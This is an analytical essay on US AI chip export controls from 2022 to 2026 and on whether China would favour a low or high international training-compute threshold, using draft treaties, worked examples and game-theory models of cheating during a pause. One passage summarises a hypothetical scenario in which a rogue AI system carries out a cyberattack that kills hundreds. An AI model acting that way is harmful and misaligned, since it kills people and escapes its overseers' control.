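# US chip export controls and China's interest in an international compute threshold

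## Training thresholds and the US chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Over the same period, researchers who fear catastrophic risks from AI have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) treats China and the United States as the two states whose participation is essential. By joining, China would accept a limit on computation when it is already short of chips, partly because of the US controls. Whether it would want a low limit, a high limit or no limit at all depends first on what a training limit and the chip controls each restrict, because they apply to different quantities.

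### How to count a training run

A large AI model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well. The text is split into tokens, each about a word or less. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

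Nobody needs to count the operations one by one. A standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. For each token the computer multiplies by every parameter once and adds up the results, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, and that takes about four more. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion training tokens (10^13). Its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a realistic size. Scher and colleagues put R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. (Some models, DeepSeek-V3 among them, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and the estimate then counts only that fraction.)

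The same total amount of computation can come from many chips in a short time or from few chips over a long one. Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a yardstick, performs just under 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a well-managed training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate the hypothetical model needs about 175,000 chip-days, which is half a year on 1,000 H100s or two and a half weeks on 10,000.

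### Ceilings and licensing triggers

A threshold is an amount of training compute above which an agreement's rules apply. It can be a ceiling, above which nobody may train a model, or a licensing trigger, above which developers may train only with approval or under monitoring. One agreement can contain both. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval from the coalition of member states, which also monitors the run. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers have no duties.

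China's interest depends on whether the threshold is a ceiling or a licensing trigger. A ceiling rules out larger training runs, so the state with more chips gives up more because it could have gone further above the limit. A licensing trigger does not by itself rule out any run. The leading state can continue large runs once it has approval, while the state behind it must open its projects to outside scrutiny and may need someone else's permission to catch up. Who grants approval therefore matters a great deal under a trigger. In the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China are the initial members of the governing council, so China would at least be more than an applicant. These interests are inferred from what each rule would take away and are not a reported Chinese position.

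The proposed thresholds vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten for the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals and found that four specify thresholds. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table gives limits on computing speed (FLOP per second, or a number of chips), which some proposals add to their limits on total training compute.

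| Proposal | Ceiling (FLOP) | Licensing trigger (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | no more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

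The figures for Scher and colleagues match those in their draft, but Koopmanschap and Barten say the lower threshold triggers only monitoring, while the draft also requires approval. The other three rows give the values as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. Koopmanschap and Barten also list a separate limit in the Scher draft of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training that developers give a model after the main run.

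The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. The hypothetical model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal under the strictest draft, legal under the next, and too small to need a licence under the other two. DeepSeek-R1 also exceeds the strictest ceiling. The question of whether China would accept "a compute threshold" therefore means little unless the threshold is specified.

Scher and colleagues say they chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale of training a model becomes dangerous, and they think setting the line too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They also expect better methods and data to make a model trained at 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time an agreement takes effect than it would be now. They leave the figure open to change during negotiation and afterwards.

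A lower threshold also requires more inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can still find most data centres with 10,000 H100s or more, if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They add that this figure rests on a single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. At the 40% rate, reaching 10^27 FLOP within a year takes about 80,000 H100s, which are hard to conceal. Reaching 10^24 takes 1,000 H100s about a month, and a site of that size has cooling equipment much like a hospital's or a hotel's. Enforcing a low threshold therefore requires inspectors to know about every modest machine room in the country. This is why the strictest draft has a 16-chip limit, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A government that dislikes foreign inspectors thus has a reason to prefer a high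 threshold, regardless of how many chips it owns.

### The chip controls from 2022 to 2025

The chip controls are export rules written by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department that also decides on licence applications. Its rule of October 7, 2022 covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain items for manufacturing chips, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In a later press release, BIS said the controls aim to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The manufacturing controls prolong any shortage, because a country without the best tools cannot easily replace the chips it cannot buy.

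US officials have to define which chips count as advanced, and they have changed the definition as the industry adapted to it. Under the 2022 rule, whether a chip needed an export licence depended partly on its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. This speed matters because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips that must constantly share results. Nvidia responded to the rule with the A800 and H800, chips for the Chinese market with slower interconnects.

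A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its chip rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the main change as a switch from interconnect speed to performance density, which is processing performance divided by chip area. Manufacturers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing a chip's interconnect. Splitting a large processor into several small ones didn't help either, because each small one is as dense as the original. Chips just under the new limits could still require advance notice to BIS. The agency also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips to China through third countries.

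These rules measure a chip's processing speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Because TPP measures speed, it puts no limit on how long anyone may run a chip.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to certain high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. BIS describes this memory as important for advanced computing. Without it, a Chinese firm that can make a good processor still cannot make a good AI chip. In January 2025 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), aimed at foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) and at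 firms that package finished chips. These companies must now presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, which makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have one made abroad under a false description.

In the same month, the US issued the most ambitious of its rules, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could buy chips without limit. China and the other states under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would normally refuse a licence. Each remaining country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

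The Diffusion Rule also contained a training threshold. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The threshold applied to exporting finished models, and American companies could still train above it freely. Still, a government wrote a figure for training compute into law, and that figure lies between the middle and the top of the range of ceilings that researchers have proposed.

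The rule never operated. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, and the older controls on China stayed in force throughout. BIS warned that same May that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, risked breaking US export law. It also warned that training AI models for Chinese firms in data centres anywhere might in some cases support prohibited military uses.

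By then Chinese firms had found ways to use US chips outside China, including buying them through foreign subsidiaries. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had let such subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, "very likely at scale", according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. Commerce Department guidance in 2026 stated that firms headquartered in China need a licence wherever they take delivery, but it did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had.

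The other way was remote access, which meant renting chips that stay in somebody else's data centre. In October 2023 BIS had barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it had not said whether this covered a foreign data centre that sells computing time to a Chinese customer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as a result, and data centres there supplied computing to China.

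### The H200 rule and the remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made two large changes to the chip controls in 2026, one loosening them and the other tightening them. The loosening came in January, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read from its own memory, is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing power with more and faster memory, qualifies, but the newer Blackwell generation does not.

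Under case-by-case review, an exporter may get approval, but the conditions are heavy. The exporter must certify that American buyers have enough of the product and that making it for China will not take factory capacity away from them. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the volume that goes to US customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised use of the computing power. The cap directly affects the compute gap, here the ratio of American to Chinese AI computing capacity. The looser controls let China's stock grow, but the cap and the exclusion of the best chips leave the American lead in place.

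The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the chip controls in November 2026 with a rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The press release is dated November 15, and the rule went on public display the next day and took effect on November 19. In it, BIS says it wants to prevent the use of these chips "at a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models. (Under an executive order, the document uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence".) The Diffusion Rule had set its threshold for models at a total of 10^26 training operations. The new rule is also aimed at training, but it limits the computing power that a data centre provides.

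The rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, in any foreign country, that gives companies from China or another embargoed state more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts that at about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit also applies to data centres that share their workload over a network, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting a large job among smaller sites. It also covers chips already in place. A data centre that later starts to serve Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence at that point, and those already doing so had 90 days to get one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS will review applications case by case, and that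 computing is exempt if it serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

The same rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS also tightened the presumption for foundries and packagers.

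It is uncertain how firmly the remote-access limit will hold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, and that the agency had supported a bill in Congress to give it the power to restrict such sales. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule covered them all along, a claim that National Law Review openly derides. ChinaTalk welcomes the rule but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it, and notes that it does not currently cover data centres inside the United States. The outcome matters because chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing capacity, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

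Chinese officials would have seen the US government open one channel in January and move to close another in November, both times by administrative rule. Anyone in China considering a long-term treaty has to account for US controls that can loosen or tighten within a year.

### The stock of chips and the size of a run

A training threshold and the US chip controls limit different things. Training compute is the number of chips, times the useful speed of each, times the length of the run. The chip controls restrict the first two factors, which reduces the computing power a country can gather without limiting how it uses that power. A threshold caps the total compute for a single run. It does not limit how many chips a country owns or how many permitted runs it carries out.

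The November 2026 rule permits a Chinese company to rent 760 H100s abroad. If the company kept them all on one job, it would reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the proposed ceilings, in about 38 days, 10^25 in a little over a year, and 10^27 in about a century. So an amount of computing that BIS considers too small to need a licence is enough to break the strictest of the proposed treaties, but nowhere near enough to break the most permissive ones.

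Suppose one state has a million H100s and another has 100,000, and each can use its whole stock for a single run at the usual 40% utilization, which is generous at that scale. With no threshold, a hundred days of training gives the larger state a run of about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP and the smaller one a tenth of that. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the larger state reaches the limit in a month and the smaller in ten months. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, they reach it in seven hours and three days, so in practice both can train models of the same size.

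The ceiling does not restrict other uses of chips. The larger state can still carry out ten times as many permitted runs, try ten times as many experiments and serve ten times as many users. The chip controls have nearly the opposite effect. They reduce all of those activities in the state they target, but that state may still gather its chips for one very large run if it is willing to wait. Waiting has drawbacks, because methods improve during a long run and chips that spend ten months on one model can't be used for anything else in that time.

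An agreement can also combine training thresholds with chip controls. According to the comparison in Koopmanschap and Barten, the drafts by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues combine their ceilings with caps on chip production and export controls on AI chips. Those export controls are meant to keep chips out of places the agreement doesn't supervise. The current US controls treat China as such a place, but China would be supervised if it joined the agreement. A treaty could change the US controls to reflect this, but it would need a clause to do so, because a threshold alone would leave them all in force.

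## The case that China would want a low ceiling

The United States has more AI chips than China, and the chip controls help keep it ahead. A ceiling on training runs would let American companies keep their chips but stop them from training a model that no Chinese company has the chips to match. China would lose nothing at first, as long as the ceiling was no lower than its own largest run. Since China can't freely buy the chips it lacks, the argument goes, a treaty with a low ceiling would be its easiest way to catch up, because it would make those chips matter less.

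The argument is stronger if AI systems take over much of AI research. A company whose models help build better models might then turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, through a process known as an intelligence explosion. A government that expects to be behind has a strong reason to prevent this, and a limit on training is one of the few things it could plausibly ask for. Analysts have to infer all of this from China's interests. Researchers at an American institute, not Chinese officials, wrote the two documents that come closest to making the argument explicitly.

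### An agreement that mostly monitors the United States

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) ends with a few short stories about how such agreements might come about. In one, an American company works with the US government and builds a system that can do almost all the work humans do remotely. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other state has stolen the system. Chinese leaders fear that the Americans will use it to set off an intelligence explosion, and they threaten war if development continues. To avoid a war that might turn nuclear, the two governments sign a "mostly one-directional agreement" under which China checks that American AI development is moving slowly. The United States might also share some of the benefits, for instance by giving China access to the previous generation of models.

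Scher and Thiergart call these stories plausible but not their main predictions. They set this one in early 2026, which has passed. They explain the lopsided monitoring by China's lack of compute, which leaves inspectors little to monitor there. A ceiling would be similarly lopsided. It would set the same limit for both countries, but only American companies would have to shrink their largest runs.

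The motive is different in another of the stories, where a rogue AI system carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. Both governments then restrict new training runs because each fears that the other will otherwise race ahead. If China mainly fears the United States, it needs a ceiling low enough to hold American companies back, but if it mainly fears AI itself, the ceiling has to be low enough to be safe, even if that is far below what Chinese companies already do.

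### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the largest American training run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the largest Chinese one is 3 × 10^25. The American run is about 17 times as large, a lead of 1.2 orders of magnitude. Under a ceiling, each state's largest run would be its present size or the ceiling, whichever is smaller.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Largest US run | Largest Chinese run | US lead (orders of magnitude) | US gives up | China gives up |
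|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would not yet constrain either country. Lowering it from 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, the size of China's largest run, would shrink the American lead without limiting China. Below 3 × 10^25, both countries would lose the same amount and the lead would stay at zero, so on relative standing alone, China does best with a ceiling at its own largest run.

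China would go lower only if it valued the added safety. Suppose it places a value *a* on each order of magnitude of its own training compute, and a value *s* on each order of magnitude by which the world's largest run shrinks, because it thinks smaller runs are less likely to produce something dangerous. Once the ceiling is below 3 × 10^25, China loses *a* and gains *s* each time the ceiling drops by another order of magnitude, so it wants a lower ceiling only if *s* is greater than *a*.

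The example also assumes that both countries' training runs stay the same size, but real ones grow. If Chinese companies quadrupled the size of their largest run each year, they would reach a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP in about ten months. China would then have closed the American lead without giving anything up. A Chinese government confident of this growth might prefer a ceiling somewhat above its present largest run, since it could accept a gap that would soon close. If it expected its chip supply to stagnate, it would want the ceiling set at the size of its present largest run from the start.

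### The reasons for a ceiling of 10^24

In the example, the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would reduce China's maximum training compute by 1.5 orders of magnitude without improving its relative standing, so relative standing alone could not justify a ceiling nearly that low.

The draft sets its limit for safety reasons. It says that limiting what a model can do would be preferable, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training, so it uses training compute as a stand-in. It also says that models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP should be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. That limit is slightly below the scale of near-frontier models of August 2025. As precedents for states accepting limits below what they already had, the draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START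 treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and nobody can recall those whose weights are public. The draft therefore lets people go on using these models but forbids training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues list among the costs of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". According to the low-ceiling argument, China would gain from the loss of that lead. China would also gain a say over American training that it can't get any other way. The draft requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve runs under the ceiling in writing, and either side can refuse. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre could therefore block a run five hundred times smaller than the largest American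 one in the example. Both governments would have to agree to raise the ceiling for more than thirty days. The Americans would have the same powers over China, but the veto on raising the ceiling is worth more to China, which has fewer chips, because a higher ceiling helps the state with more chips first.

In exchange, China, like every other member, would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, and would then have to let inspectors in. A government that cares about relative standing and dislikes foreign inspectors could get the standing it wants from a ceiling of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with less inspection. China therefore seems unlikely to choose 10^24 unless its leaders come to share much of the drafters' fear of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

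### How the chip controls move China's preferred ceiling

If China prefers a ceiling at the size of its own largest training run, chip controls affect how high that ceiling is. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about three months at the usual 40% utilization. Suppose tighter controls, such as an effective ban on renting chips abroad, left Chinese developers with half as many chips for such a run. Their largest run in the same time, and so China's preferred ceiling, would fall to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A ceiling of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would then leave the United States with a twofold lead (0.3 orders of magnitude).

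Relief from export controls would raise the ceiling China prefers. If it tripled the chips available for a single run, China could train at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and would prefer a ceiling there, because the old one would limit it to about a third of the compute it could use. If relief ever let China match the largest American runs, a ceiling could not improve its relative standing, and safety would be its only remaining reason to want one.

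These shifts are smaller in practice than the change in chip numbers suggests, because a developer with half the chips can run them for twice as long or take chips away from other work. Still, the direction is clear enough, and it complicates any attempt to offer China chips in exchange for restraint. The controls give China a reason to accept a strict ceiling, which it would then have reason to regret if they were eased. The draft by Scher and colleagues has this problem. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, although sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both governments. If China joined and then bought a great many American chips, it would soon want a higher ceiling, which the United States could veto.

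Tight export controls make a low ceiling attractive to Beijing, but they also weaken Washington's reason to offer one. Scher and Thiergart note that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very good security around model weights preserve the American lead. The US government could then control frontier development through domestic law, at least in the short term.

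### What the larger stock of chips can still do

Chips have uses besides the largest training runs, so the gap between those runs is not the same as the gap in capability. The worked example treats the two as equal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on training compute does not pause AI development, even if it is below what developers commonly use. Better data and algorithms keep improving the models that fit under the limit.

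Developers find better algorithms partly by experiment, and a ceiling on single runs still allows many experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and counts how many developers could still have made under various compute limits. It concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although quite low ones might slow it somewhat. The state with more chips can therefore keep searching for better methods on a larger scale.

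Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if American companies stayed one year ahead in their methods and kept them secret, an American model trained at the ceiling would be as good as a Chinese one trained with three times as much compute. That advantage is about half an order of magnitude, similar to the lead the United States keeps under the 10^26 ceiling in the table. A low ceiling would still remove more than half of the original gap.

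The draft treaty tries to address this by restricting research. Monitored training runs may use only methods on an approved list. Members would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check that the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do frontier research are not working on forbidden topics. China would have a strong interest in this part of the draft, since without it the American stock of chips would keep much of its value. But it is far harder for inspectors to check what researchers are working on than to count chips.

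A low ceiling would also have a disadvantage for China that the table omits. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report his view that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so that slowing the United States slows China too. If he is right, a ceiling at China's own largest run would improve China's standing relative to the United States but leave its companies with less to learn from.

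The larger stock matters most if the agreement ends. In the earlier illustration, the United States has a million H100s and China has 100,000. If the ceiling lapsed, the United States could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, while China would need almost five months. Within a month, the United States would regain the lead that the ceiling had removed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place may allow a country to break out too quickly for others to stop it. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, but they keep the chips so that people can go on using today's models.

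A long pause can make the restart problem worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a US-China deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that this deal pauses software progress while the two countries build up huge amounts of compute. Those chips could help researchers make AI safer, but they would also greatly speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. Forethought is worried about the danger to everyone, but a Chinese negotiator would also worry that the speed-up would be greatest in the country with the most chips.

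The rules for raising the ceiling and for leaving the agreement therefore matter to China almost as much as the ceiling itself. Finke imagines the limit rising in steps as states meet agreed conditions. In the worked example, a step from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would give the United States back half an order of magnitude of its compute advantage as soon as it took effect. Finke also recommends that states give four months' notice before withdrawing, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. That would give China enough time to construct a building, but not to get the chips to fill it.

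### Whether a long pause favours the leader or the follower

Compute also grows while an agreement holds, which affects how long each side has to react if the other cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower who both stop research on more capable AI but keep adding chips. The follower starts six months behind, close to the seven months Finke uses for the current gap between American and Chinese models.

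Suppose the follower secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader already knows. If its own research moves at a constant speed *a*, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month, the time it needs to catch up is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Diffusion slows as the gap closes because less remains to copy. Closing the last part of the gap depends on the follower's own research, so a follower six months behind takes about 12 months to catch up. In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up as its compute grows, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret effort that begins one year into the pause then needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that begins after two years needs 5.7, although the visible gap between the two countries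 hasn't changed.

The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and getting caught in time leads to a race worth 1.0. If *p* is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

which requires *p* to be at least 32%. The less time there is, the more monitoring it takes to reach this figure. At Gan's baseline cost, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worth it once the time available falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement viable until month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. The shrinking of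 the response time is the sturdier result, because it needs only that compute keeps growing while the frontier stands still.

After a two-year pause, the follower can overtake in less than half the time it needed at the start, which seems to favour China, but the leader can cheat too, and its chips also multiply. In one version of the model, a secret advance by the leader becomes decisive once it equals the first 12 months of normal full-speed development. After a two-year pause, the leader can do this in 3.9 months. The follower then has less time to react than the leader has, and the agreement stops being viable in month 12.4. If a decisive advance requires 18 months of normal progress instead, the leader needs 6.5 months, and the follower is again the more urgent threat.

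Catching up with a paused leader may not be worth much anyway. Gan models a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out a full 36-month pause. The follower overtakes, but the leader still reaches the model's final milestone first, in month 39.6. That milestone is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower loses its lead because it has nobody left to copy once it is in front, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. A growing stock of chips therefore favours the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government can use it before either side gets any further. If what matters is finishing first, the leader keeps the advantage, and a Chinese government that signed a low ceiling would have more reason than the US to worry about the other side cheating.

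Gan's model fits the two countries imperfectly, because its leader and follower are generic, their compute grows at the same rate, and the pause stops capability research altogether, which a ceiling on training runs doesn't do. With those reservations, the model also has implications for the chip controls. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Tight controls therefore give the United States more time to respond to Chinese cheating, and relief shortens that time, but tight controls don't lengthen the time China has to respond to American cheating.

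*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses a simpler game to examine when either side would want to pause at all. Two states each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If they fear it less, the result depends on how far ahead the leader is. If they are nearly level, both race, because each has a real chance of winning by cutting corners on safety. If the gap is wider, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

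A laggard in that last position would want a ceiling that bound only the leader. A ceiling set at the size of China's largest training run would come close to this when signed, since no Chinese company would have to change anything. It would start to hold China back later, as Chinese companies became able to exceed it. By then the two countries' best models would be about equal. To the extent that this equality puts them near parity in the game, Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest there. China would then have to decide whether it still feared an uncontrolled AI, or the American chips it would face outside the agreement, enough to stay in.

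## The case that China would want a high threshold

A ceiling that suits China when it signs would hold it back once Chinese companies could train larger models. If the Chinese government expects its chip supply to grow, it has a reason to ask for a ceiling well above China's largest training run today. It also has a reason to want a high licensing trigger, because Chinese developers wouldn't need foreign approval for training runs below it. Analysts have to infer both reasons from China's interests, as they do with its reasons for wanting a low ceiling.

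### Exemption below a licensing trigger

In the worked example, the largest American run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the largest Chinese one is 3 × 10^25. With a licensing trigger at 10^26 FLOP, only the American company would need approval for its next large run. If China also had a seat on the body that grants approval, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, its officials would vote on American runs while no Chinese run would be large enough to need a vote. Such a trigger helps China's relative standing less than a low ceiling does, but it also requires less of China.

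A high threshold would also require less inspection. Reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year takes about 8,000 H100s, which is close to the smallest size at which satellites can find most data centres. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes only 800, so a threshold there would bring inspectors into many more Chinese data centres.

The exemption would be temporary, however. If China's largest run tripled each year, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 13 months. A threshold of 4 × 10^26 would exempt Chinese companies for about two years and four months, but it would apply only to the largest American runs. American negotiators would have little reason to accept a threshold that only their own companies cross.

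### What a low trigger would cost Chinese developers

Two of the published proposals, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, set their licensing trigger at 10^25 FLOP. The same trigger would burden the two countries differently. The American frontier is concentrated in a few rich companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. China has many mid-sized developers some way behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall below the trigger, but a successor trained with three times as much compute would exceed it. Each company that crossed it would need a licence and have to let foreign inspectors see how it trains its models.

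Many of these companies publish open-weight models, which anyone may download and fine-tune (train a little further on their own data). American firms also fine-tune these models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks said the startups Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on Kimi K2.5. Any law with a training threshold has to specify how to count the compute in a fine-tuned model. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a startup fine-tunes it with another 10^21. If the law counts only the fine-tuning, the total is one ten-thousandth of a 10^25 threshold, but if it also counts the original run, the startup is over the threshold before it does any training.

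The law also has to define who the developer is. In a draft US statute by Dean W. Ball, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the fine-tuned version. If the compute count for that version includes the original training run, every small company that adapts a large open-weight model would take on the duties of a frontier developer. Those companies could avoid the duties by choosing a model below the threshold. A Chinese developer that trained a model above it would then lose users, even if it got its own licence easily.

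A licensing body might also refuse to let the developer publish the weights, because nobody can supervise how others use them afterwards. A company that sells access to a closed model wouldn't have this problem.

### The dispute over a 10^25 trigger in US law

A dispute in Washington in late 2026 shows how such a threshold can affect the users of open-weight models. It began with a policy framework that Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, proposed in June. The framework would impose duties such as safety testing, outside evaluation and incident reporting on developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the press obtained a draft bill based on the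 framework in October, and that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the text.

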